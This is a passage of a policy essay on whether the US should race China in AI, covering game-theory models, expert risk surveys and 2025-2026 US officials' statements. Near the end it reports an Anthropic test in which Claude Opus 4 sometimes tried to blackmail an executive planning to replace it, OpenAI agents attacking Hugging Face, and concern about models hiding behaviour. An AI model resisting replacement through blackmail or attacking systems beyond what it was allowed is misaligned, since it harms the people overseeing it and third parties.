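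Under the revised numbers, the United States still has only a weak reason to hold back. If it is certain that China will hold back, it gets 3 whether it races or not. If there is any chance that China will race, the United States does better by racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only if holding back together is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has further benefits, which could make it worth more.

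For a trust dilemma, suppose that joint restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, a joint race 2 and holding back alone 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what each country expects of the other. Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. On average, the United States gets 4*p* by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by racing. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A president who saw a 60 per cent chance of Chinese restraint should race, even though both countries would rather hold back together.

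Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers to rely on the order of their payoffs, not the exact numbers. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but not to work out how much trust a country needs to hold back. Katzke and Futerman value joint restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a joint race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. With those payoffs, the United States should hold back if the chance of Chinese restraint is greater than one in nine, because holding back gains it 8 if China does the same and loses it only 1 if China races.

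If the race is a trust dilemma, an agreement could therefore last, but it doesn't follow that the United States should hold back before it has one. Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives each country better reason to expect the other to hold back.

### What turns one game into the other

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how dangerous AI has to be before joint restraint becomes the best outcome. If nobody builds superintelligence, each country gets 0. If one country builds it alone, it either wins or causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*).

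If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that winning might be worth a great deal to a leader who hoped superintelligence would prevent death from old age, which would raise the threshold.

The formula does not include the harm from losing to China, because a country cannot lose a race to a rival that is holding back. Believing that a Chinese victory would be terrible therefore does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

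The more the United States fears a Chinese victory, the more it must trust China to hold back before doing so itself. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to China is as bad as winning is good, the essay's model implies that the United States should hold back when it sees more than a 44 per cent chance that China will too. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. An official who dreads a Chinese victory therefore has good reason to demand strict verification, but could still prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

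The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result. In its model, each country chooses normal or accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but harms both countries, for example by increasing the danger of uncontrolled AI or war. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the improvement in a country's chance of being first, multiplied by the advantage of being first instead of second, is greater than that harm.

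Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. That gain is worth a fifth of the advantage of being first, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the shared harm from accelerating exceeds that amount. As in the worked example, even a huge advantage justifies much less danger when speed adds only a little to the chance of gaining it.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI possibly arriving in any round. Until it arrives, both earn ordinary returns from AI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both can then keep holding back if each expects the other to punish cheating by accelerating permanently. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a cheater then has many rounds of benefits to lose. This supports Aschenbrenner's fear of a last-minute sprint, but it is also a reason to seek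 an agreement early.

In the RAND model, however, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. This assumption favours racing, because a country that joins a race then adds no danger, so racing is always the best reply to a rival that races. If joining a race made an accident or a war more likely, holding back could sometimes be better even against a rival that was certain to race.

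### Hostility and safety

How much a country fears its rival's victory may also affect how carefully it races. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

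Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of a disaster. The results below are for two teams whose capabilities and safety levels both range from 0 to 1.

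| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the danger in every case, and adding teams usually increases it. When enmity is 1 and teams have no information, increasing the number of teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 50 to 80 per cent. The danger falls if capability matters much more than cutting corners, because a team then gains little by taking risks.

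Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader takes more risks if the second team is close behind. This complicates the case for pacing and inspections, since both require governments to learn how far apart they are.

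Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information can have opposite effects. States compete less when they discover a large gap between them, so information about a comfortable American lead might calm both sides. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Believing that AI is decisive can therefore raise the risk of accidents, because it makes each gain in speed seem more valuable.

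In *Racing to the Precipice*, fear of a rival's victory makes disaster more likely. The worked example treated the loss from a Chinese victory and the chance of an accident as independent, but developers may take less care if their government considers that loss greater. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Some of the strongest advocates of racing may have that preference, and the trend in the model suggests they would take even more risks.

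In the 2013 model, teams cannot agree to stop. Every team competes, even a perfectly careful one, though its caution lowers its score.

### Four possible worlds

The May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues does let states pause. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model, the harm from a catastrophe can be far greater than the loss from a rival's victory.

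The model produces four kinds of outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. The table uses their formulas to show how bad a catastrophe must be to produce each world, as a multiple of the value of a safe win. As in the earlier results from this model, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low. In the last column, the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

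| World | What the states do | Evenly matched states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

The race argument describes Preemption, in which each state is too afraid of the other's victory to pause. When one country is clearly ahead, it has less reason to race because it would probably win anyway, but the follower may see cutting corners as its only hope of winning. If a catastrophe were twice as bad as a safe win is good, the United States should pause when it has a clear lead, even though China would race. If the two countries were evenly matched, it should pause only if it expected China to pause too.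 This supports Amodei's idea that a lead lets a country slow down, but it also suggests that an American lead gives China less reason to do the same.

A pause is more attractive when it is less certain whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, because speeding up is then less likely to decide who wins. When Roussel and colleagues double their measure of uncertainty, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

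Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anyone can check the formulas, but two of the assumptions favour restraint. One is that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe. If a pause instead carries a 5 per cent risk, the threshold at which evenly matched states can keep a joint pause rises only from 1.6 to about 2.

Roussel and colleagues also put the risk from racing at 15 per cent, based on surveys that include one of more than 2,700 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. But the surveys covered AI in general, and some of the danger would remain without a race, so they don't show how much racing adds.

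The states also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. Neither can continue at the slower, safer pace that Amodei wants. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly think that losing control of AI would be very costly. Their examples of government action, such as the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the governments that have to decide now.

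In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also found that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Since three separate models give similar results, the general lesson is probably sound. But none of them can show that the danger is large enough in reality, because the modelers had to choose the numbers.

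### The numbers nobody has

The most important unknown is how much racing would change the chance of an accident. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no data on how competitive pressure affects the risk. Researchers can measure how often today's models misbehave, but those measurements do not show how much an extra year would help in controlling much more capable ones.

It is just as hard to tell how much American speed lowers the chance of a Chinese victory. The effect could be small if China can steal or copy American models, or if American racing prompts China to race harder. The effect also depends on how decisive a lead would be. CFR's *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, which surveyed experts about 2035, found that they had little confidence in their own forecasts of how concentrated the most advanced AI would be.

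How bad extinction would be compared with a Chinese victory is partly a moral judgement. Someone who cares about all future generations may consider extinction far worse, while someone who expects a Chinese dictatorship to last for millions of years may think the gap is much smaller. More evidence about AI would not settle this disagreement, although it could show how likely a permanent dictatorship is.

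Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They don't all mean the same thing by catastrophe. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

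Surveys at least reduce the influence of a few famous people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording, for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems in haste. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial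 Intelligence*, notes that most established risk-management frameworks would class a 10 per cent chance over five years as intolerable.

These figures seem much higher than the others partly because the experts used a lower bar for catastrophe: more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The risks also overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The 16.6 per cent is the study's most direct estimate of the danger from racing, but it covers races between companies as well as countries.

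*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer to showing how speed changes the danger. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts about catastrophes in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if it can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

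A decision by one country to race would probably account for only part of the difference of 8 percentage points, because AI might advance quickly if the technology turns out to be easy, or slowly despite a race. Even if the decision accounted for the whole difference, racing would still come out slightly ahead in the original worked example, where it is worthwhile until it adds 9 percentage points of accident risk. This gives some support for racing, but the panel's definition leaves out a loss of control that kills fewer people, and the example leaves out war.

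The experts also gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. For anyone who wants to race to protect democracy, this is another risk to weigh against a lower chance of a Chinese victory. None of these surveys included a question about how much American racing would lower that chance.

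## What US officials said about catastrophic risk in 2025

An American official who says that the United States must beat China in AI may hold any of three views about catastrophic risk:

- Denial: the catastrophe is not a real possibility, or is too remote to affect policy.
- Ranking: the catastrophe could happen, but a Chinese victory would be worse or is more likely, so speed comes first.
- Ordinary competition: AI is an industry to lead, and the official has neither decisive power nor catastrophe in view.

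An official should count as denying catastrophic risk from AI only if they reject it outright or attack the reasoning behind it. Silence isn't enough, because politicians leave out many things they believe. An official who ranks the dangers has to mention both the danger from AI and the danger from China, and put China first. One who sees the race as ordinary competition measures victory by things like jobs, exports and technical standards instead of power over a rival. These views can overlap, since an official might dismiss loss of control and still fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus.

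If evidence of danger appears, an official who sees AI only as an industry has much less reason to keep racing than one who ranks the danger of AI against the danger of losing to China, because market share isn't worth a serious chance of mass death.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's approach at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of an earlier summit. He thought governments at such conferences were usually too risk averse. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he also refused to sign the summit's final statement.

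Most of Vance's speech is consistent with ordinary competition. He wanted American AI to remain the world's gold standard, with light regulation, no ideological bias and plenty of new jobs. He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and said it would never replace human beings. Those inventions spread over decades, whereas a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap.

Vance was suspicious of the people who asked for safety rules. When a dominant company requests regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. That is a fair question, but the answer doesn't show whether the danger is real. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach to regulation. Someone could reject that approach because they think its rules do more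 harm than good, without believing that AI is safe.

Vance acknowledged danger in two passages near the end of his speech. He described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but are "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity ...". He added that if countries held themselves back on AI, which people might also think of as dangerous, they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. The comparison covers the risks from adversaries and misuse, but because a sword does nothing until somebody picks it up, it does not cover an AI system that its owner cannot control.

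Vance then added that this did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". The speech therefore does not count as outright denial, but it puts the opportunity to invent and grow richer ahead of safety. Vance promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing American AI and using it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, but he did not say that one of them might use it to dominate the world.

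### The question about a pause

Three months later, Vance came closer to discussing that possibility in an interview with Ross Douthat, a columnist for The New York Times. Douthat's previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked him whether humanity might be destroyed by its own creation. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper, which describes an American race with China in which AI systems take over AI research. In one of the paper's two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone.

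In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), an interview published on 21 May, Vance was relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. He pointed out that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and agreed with Douthat that he was predicting a relatively slow pace of change. Almost everything else about AI worried him more. He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to people, and that the world might "very soon" have no cybersecurity, leaving nobody's bank account safe. He also mentioned AI-driven trouble in space that could cripple communications.

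Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, but not to the point of "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance said he didn't know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI under the influence of the People's Republic of China.

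People who worry about AI risk disagreed about what this answer meant. Some thought it showed that Kokotajlo's warning had failed, because Vance had read a detailed account of how a race could end in disaster and his first thought about a pause was still that China might win. They expected policymakers to reject a pause every time they had to choose between pausing and beating China. Others found it remarkable that a vice president considered a pause at all. Policymakers in Washington had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, yet Vance neither mocked the idea of AI escaping control nor ruled out slowing down. They thought his doubt about whether China would also stop was reasonable.

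The hopeful reading probably describes Vance's beliefs better, while the gloomy one probably better predicts what he would have done. He did not dispute that AI could get out of control, so his answer is weak evidence that he denied the risk. He also named both dangers together, as anyone ranking them would have to. But he never said which was worse, and Douthat had asked what the government could do, not what it should do.

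Vance's reason for doubt also applies only if China does not pause. A government would hesitate for that reason in either a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would race even if China stopped. To tell which applied, Douthat would have had to ask what Vance would do if inspectors could confirm that China had paused. Vance instead turned to the Pope, saying that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Church would.

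### A hearing on how to win

Some members of Congress discussed loss of control at greater length on 25 June 2025, when the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about why American AI must lead (transcript published as *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, described AI as the space race of the century and the centre of a new Cold War, and said that leadership in AI might well determine the balance of power. He acknowledged "real risk" without explaining what it was.

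Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of rogue machines. He told his colleagues that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but also that nobody should release an American or a Chinese system "until we know it is safe". He said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He accepted that Chinese dominance and AGI itself were both dangers, and concluded that release should wait until a system is known to be safe, which advocates of racing reject. Taken literally, his rule would hold back an American developer even while a Chinese one went ahead, a case he didn't discuss.

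Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, gave the plainest statement of the premise that AI would bring decisive power. He said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and would set the rules for the rest of the world. He wanted the United States to pursue dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Like the congressional commission that made the same comparison in 2024, he attached no safety condition. Torres spent the rest of his time on chips and electricity. He may have thought the danger of accidents was unreal or secondary, or he may have had other priorities for his few minutes.

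Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, testified that the United States was in two races with China. In the first, both countries use AI tools to gain a commercial, military and geopolitical edge. The second is towards superintelligence, and Beall called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. He wanted America to win the first race. For the second, he recommended a classified programme to test for loss of control, and narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. His distinction would have made many of the statements above clearer, because an official who promises to win "the AI race" may mean only the first race while listeners take it as a promise about the second.

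#### Safety against speed

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, came closest to ranking the dangers. He said "safety and speed are conflicting values" and asked how much trying to get safety right might endanger an American victory. He agreed that safety mattered and said he didn't want to suggest a zero-sum game, but he wanted urgency about winning.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, denied that there had been a trade-off so far. He said that seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars, and that trustworthy AI would help American companies in the same way. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, disagreed. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that could go wrong and fail to go fast enough.

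Clark's comparison works for faults that customers notice. A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Clark became more cautious when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about compulsory outside checks on high-risk systems. He said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible, and that it was too early to decide because nobody had yet agreed on the tests. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called winning the race necessary but not sufficient, because developers also had to get safety right.

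#### A red line for whom?

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, expected that AI systems would soon do their own research, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. He asked how the United States could make the most of this while denying it to China, and what red line China must not cross. Beall said the line was a system that could build its own successors. Moran agreed at once and repeated that America had to win.

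But Beall was describing a danger that comes from the system, whoever owns it. If people may lose control when AI automates AI research, the country that wins a race to that point reaches the danger first. As an example of the problem, Clark had just described an Anthropic test, set at a fictional company, in which the model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. He said that nobody would want such a system to design the next one, and that a country that ignored the problem would lose the race.

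Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced AI system and create an independent power that the whole world would have to face. That possibility is awkward for advocates of racing, because an American accident would threaten Americans as much as a Chinese one. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

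Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". The committee's members did not set the administration's policy, but the hearing is good evidence that denial of catastrophic risk was not the general view among them. Both Republicans and Democrats asked about models that resisted replacement or hid their behaviour. The Florida Republican Neal Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better," after Clark told him how hard it is to find a hidden trigger in a model.

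### What the Action Plan provides for

The White House published that policy on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America’s AI Action Plan*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and had to win it, as it had won the space race. In a quotation at the front, Trump demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

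Although this sounds like a decisive advantage, America's AI Action Plan goes on to give more ordinary reasons for winning. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also predicts new medicines and materials, and even the reading of ancient scrolls. The space race is also a poor model for a winner-take-all contest, because the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for two decades after Americans walked on the Moon in 1969. In the accompanying press release (White House, 2025), Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and hoped that the world would continue to run on American technology.

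The administration proposed to win the race by removing regulations, steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and reviewing past Federal Trade Commission investigations. It also wanted to encourage open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards. That aim fits a contest for markets better than one for decisive power.

The plan also takes several dangers seriously. The copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive of AI policy documents, includes the following proposals:

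- Dangerous capabilities: The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with developers to test frontier systems for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- Biosecurity: Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this and not rely on voluntary promises.
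- Control: The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on controlling AI systems, defending them against attack and understanding how they produce their answers.
- Incidents: Federal agencies would include AI failures in their emergency planning.

These proposals show that US officials did not deny catastrophic risk altogether. The plan warned that the most powerful systems might pose new national-security risks in the near future. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, found much in the plan that would increase oversight and reduce risk while keeping America's lead. But the plan calls for testing in partnership with developers, and its section on testing gives the government no power to delay a model that fails.

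The reasons for these measures mostly concern foreign adversaries and the military. The administration wanted to test American models because foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with similar abilities. It wanted control research because developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and unpredictable systems are hard to use in national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes this difficulty in its summary. The administration treated unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI, not as a way for AI to cause a catastrophe. None of the four proposals mentions a system that resists correction, although in the introduction the administration promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", which could include such a system.

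Research that helps a general trust a model would also help a developer notice that it was misaligned. Officials could therefore have supported all of these measures whether they privately feared loss of control or thought the idea absurd. The plan would reveal more about their views if it said what the government should do when a test finds something alarming in a model that is ahead of China's.

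### Sacks and the take-off that had not happened

Sacks was much more explicit about loss of control two weeks later. On 9 August 2025, he wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (date from Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks argued that the pessimists had assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. As evidence against this, he said that the best models had similar test results, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. He added that models could not set their own goals and that people had to prompt them carefully and check their work. He called forecasts of apocalyptic job losses "as overhyped as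 AGI itself".

This is the clearest denial by any senior official that year, and unlike Vance's remarks, it includes an argument. But the evidence shows only that no take-off had happened by August 2025. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects an intelligence explosion to begin once AI can do the work of AI researchers, and he would also expect several companies to have similar models until then. Sacks conceded that the race was dynamic and that the situation "could change". By Sacks's own reasoning, Amodei's report that AI had greatly accelerated AI research since the summer of 2026 should be some evidence of a take-off, even with several companies still competing at the frontier.

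Competition does not remove the danger of misalignment either. Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. That prediction assumes that the humans in each partnership stay in charge. If several companies train their models in similar ways, the models could all have the same hidden fault.

Sacks feared one kind of AI catastrophe, in which companies and the state would work together to use AI for censorship and control. He thought this was the most likely dystopia, and that a winner-take-all market would make it more likely. Although he helped design the US race for AI dominance, this fear is a reason not to concentrate the most powerful AI in a single American project. He was pleased that five major American companies were competing.

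By November his tone had hardened. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public hostility to AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Critics make the reverse accusation against AI companies, and both accusations are weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

### Why denying a take-off weakens the case for racing

The argument in Sacks's August post applies to countries as well as companies. If no American company can pull away from the others, it is hard to see how the United States could get far enough ahead of China to dominate it. Sacks also dismissed the self-improvement that Aschenbrenner relies on to turn a lead of months into decisive power. His estimate that open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost implies that a follower is never very far behind, and he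 noted that China had gone "all-in" on open models.

An official therefore can't easily dismiss rapid take-off as a fantasy when arguing against caution, and also argue that caution is too risky because the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world. Sacks didn't make the second argument in his post. He wanted America to win the AI race, but he wrote mainly about customers, start-ups, prices and vigorous competition. His position makes sense as a view of ordinary competition and supports building better products, but it gives no reason to accept a greater danger of catastrophe to avoid Chinese domination.

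Vance's two beliefs are harder to reconcile. In May he expected AI to change the economy slowly, yet he feared that a pause could leave Americans enslaved. Both could be true if AI had military effects much sooner than economic ones. Or perhaps he imagined China gaining influence gradually through the systems it exports, as he had warned in Paris about cheap 5G equipment. But if China gained influence gradually, the United States would have time to respond, even after a pause.

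There are two better ways to deny the danger of accidents and still believe in decisive power. An official could accept that a rapid take-off is coming and argue that alignment will be easy. The race argument would then still hold, but none of these officials gave a reason to expect alignment to be easy, and the Action Plan concedes that developers often cannot explain their own models. An official could also argue that the United States might become dominant slowly, by accumulating more chips and a larger economy, but then a delay of a few months would matter little.

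Officials in the same government can support rapid AI development for conflicting reasons. One might think superintelligence is hype, another might fear it in Chinese hands, and a third might want to sell American technology abroad. Their coalition can still be stable. It is also difficult to argue with, because evidence that changes the first official's mind may make the second more determined and leave the third indifferent.

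### Which reading fits each statement

The table shows which reading best fits each statement from 2025. Krishnamoorthi's and Tokuda's statements fit none of the three, because both took loss of control seriously without prioritizing an American victory over preventing it.

| Speaker or document | Date | Closest reading | Grounds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris speech | 11 February | Ordinary competition | Stresses growth, jobs and exports; keeps safety in second place | Fair |
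| Vance, Douthat interview | 21 May | Ranking, but undecided | Doubts a pause because China might not join it | Thin |
| Moolenaar | 25 June | Unclear | Says AI may decide the balance of power; doesn't specify the risks | Too thin |
| Krishnamoorthi | 25 June | None of the three | Fears both dangers; wants no release before proof of safety | Good |
| Torres | 25 June | Denial or ranking | Expects superintelligence to be decisive; doesn't mention accidents | Too thin |
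| Johnson | 25 June | Ranking | Thinks safety can cost speed; stresses winning | Fair |
| Moran | 25 June | Ranking, perhaps | Mentions AI beyond human control; still wants to win | Thin |
| Tokuda | 25 June | None of the three | Fears that any country could lose control | Fair |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | Ordinary competition | Aims for standards and markets; plans for misuse | Good on misuse, thin on loss of control |
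| Rubio | 23 July | Unclear | Calls winning non-negotiable | Too thin |
| Sacks, post on X | 9 August | Denial of rapid take-off, with ordinary competition | Points to similar models and strong competition | Good |
| Sacks on "doomers" | November | Denial | Attacks the critics' motives | Thin |

These public statements may not fully reflect what the officials believed. Vance was addressing European governments in Paris and wanted them to regulate American companies less. Rubio's remark comes from a press release. The evidence of how officials ranked winning against catastrophic risk is especially weak, because it is limited to one unscripted answer from Vance and some questions by members of Congress who had only a few minutes each. None of the officials who put winning first said how dangerous AI would have to become before the United States should slow down.

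## What the administration decided when the risks became concrete in 2026

In 2026, officials had to make decisions about particular models and incidents. Those decisions are better evidence of what they believed than their statements in 2025, when they could talk about catastrophic risk without having to act on it. An official who accepts the danger from AI but considers a Chinese victory worse should become more willing to slow down as evidence of accidents grows, though perhaps not enough to stop racing, while one who denies the danger should carry on as before.

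Until July, most of the new evidence was about misuse. AI models had become good enough at finding security flaws to be very useful to a criminal or a foreign government. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was evidence about loss of control. Someone who feared only misuse might therefore have acted in the spring and seen little reason to do more in the autumn.

### The voluntary order

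In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risks from Anthropic's Mythos model. Bessent called the model "very powerful" and said some banks were better prepared than others (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). The White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

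Most of the draft concerned the government's own computers. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the part on AI developers let a company ask the government whether a new model was a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking abilities passed a threshold based on classified tests by the National Security Agency. If it was, the company could give officials and trusted partners up to 90 days before release to use the model to look for security flaws. The draft stated that the scheme did not authorise compulsory licensing.

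Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He also worried that the order "could have been a blocker", according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks, who had left his job as the president's AI adviser but still had influence with him, reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted".

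Trump's stated reason was the lead over China, which is consistent with ranking the danger of losing it above the danger the order was meant to reduce. But he didn't mention the second danger, so it is unclear whether he weighed it at all. The order also posed little threat to the lead, because companies could refuse to take part and a review before release delays customers much more than research. The developer can keep using the model to build the next one. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that waiting 90 days does real harm to a company in a fast-moving market, but they think the review is worth it. Sacks's warning about China depends mostly on his prediction that the scheme would become compulsory.

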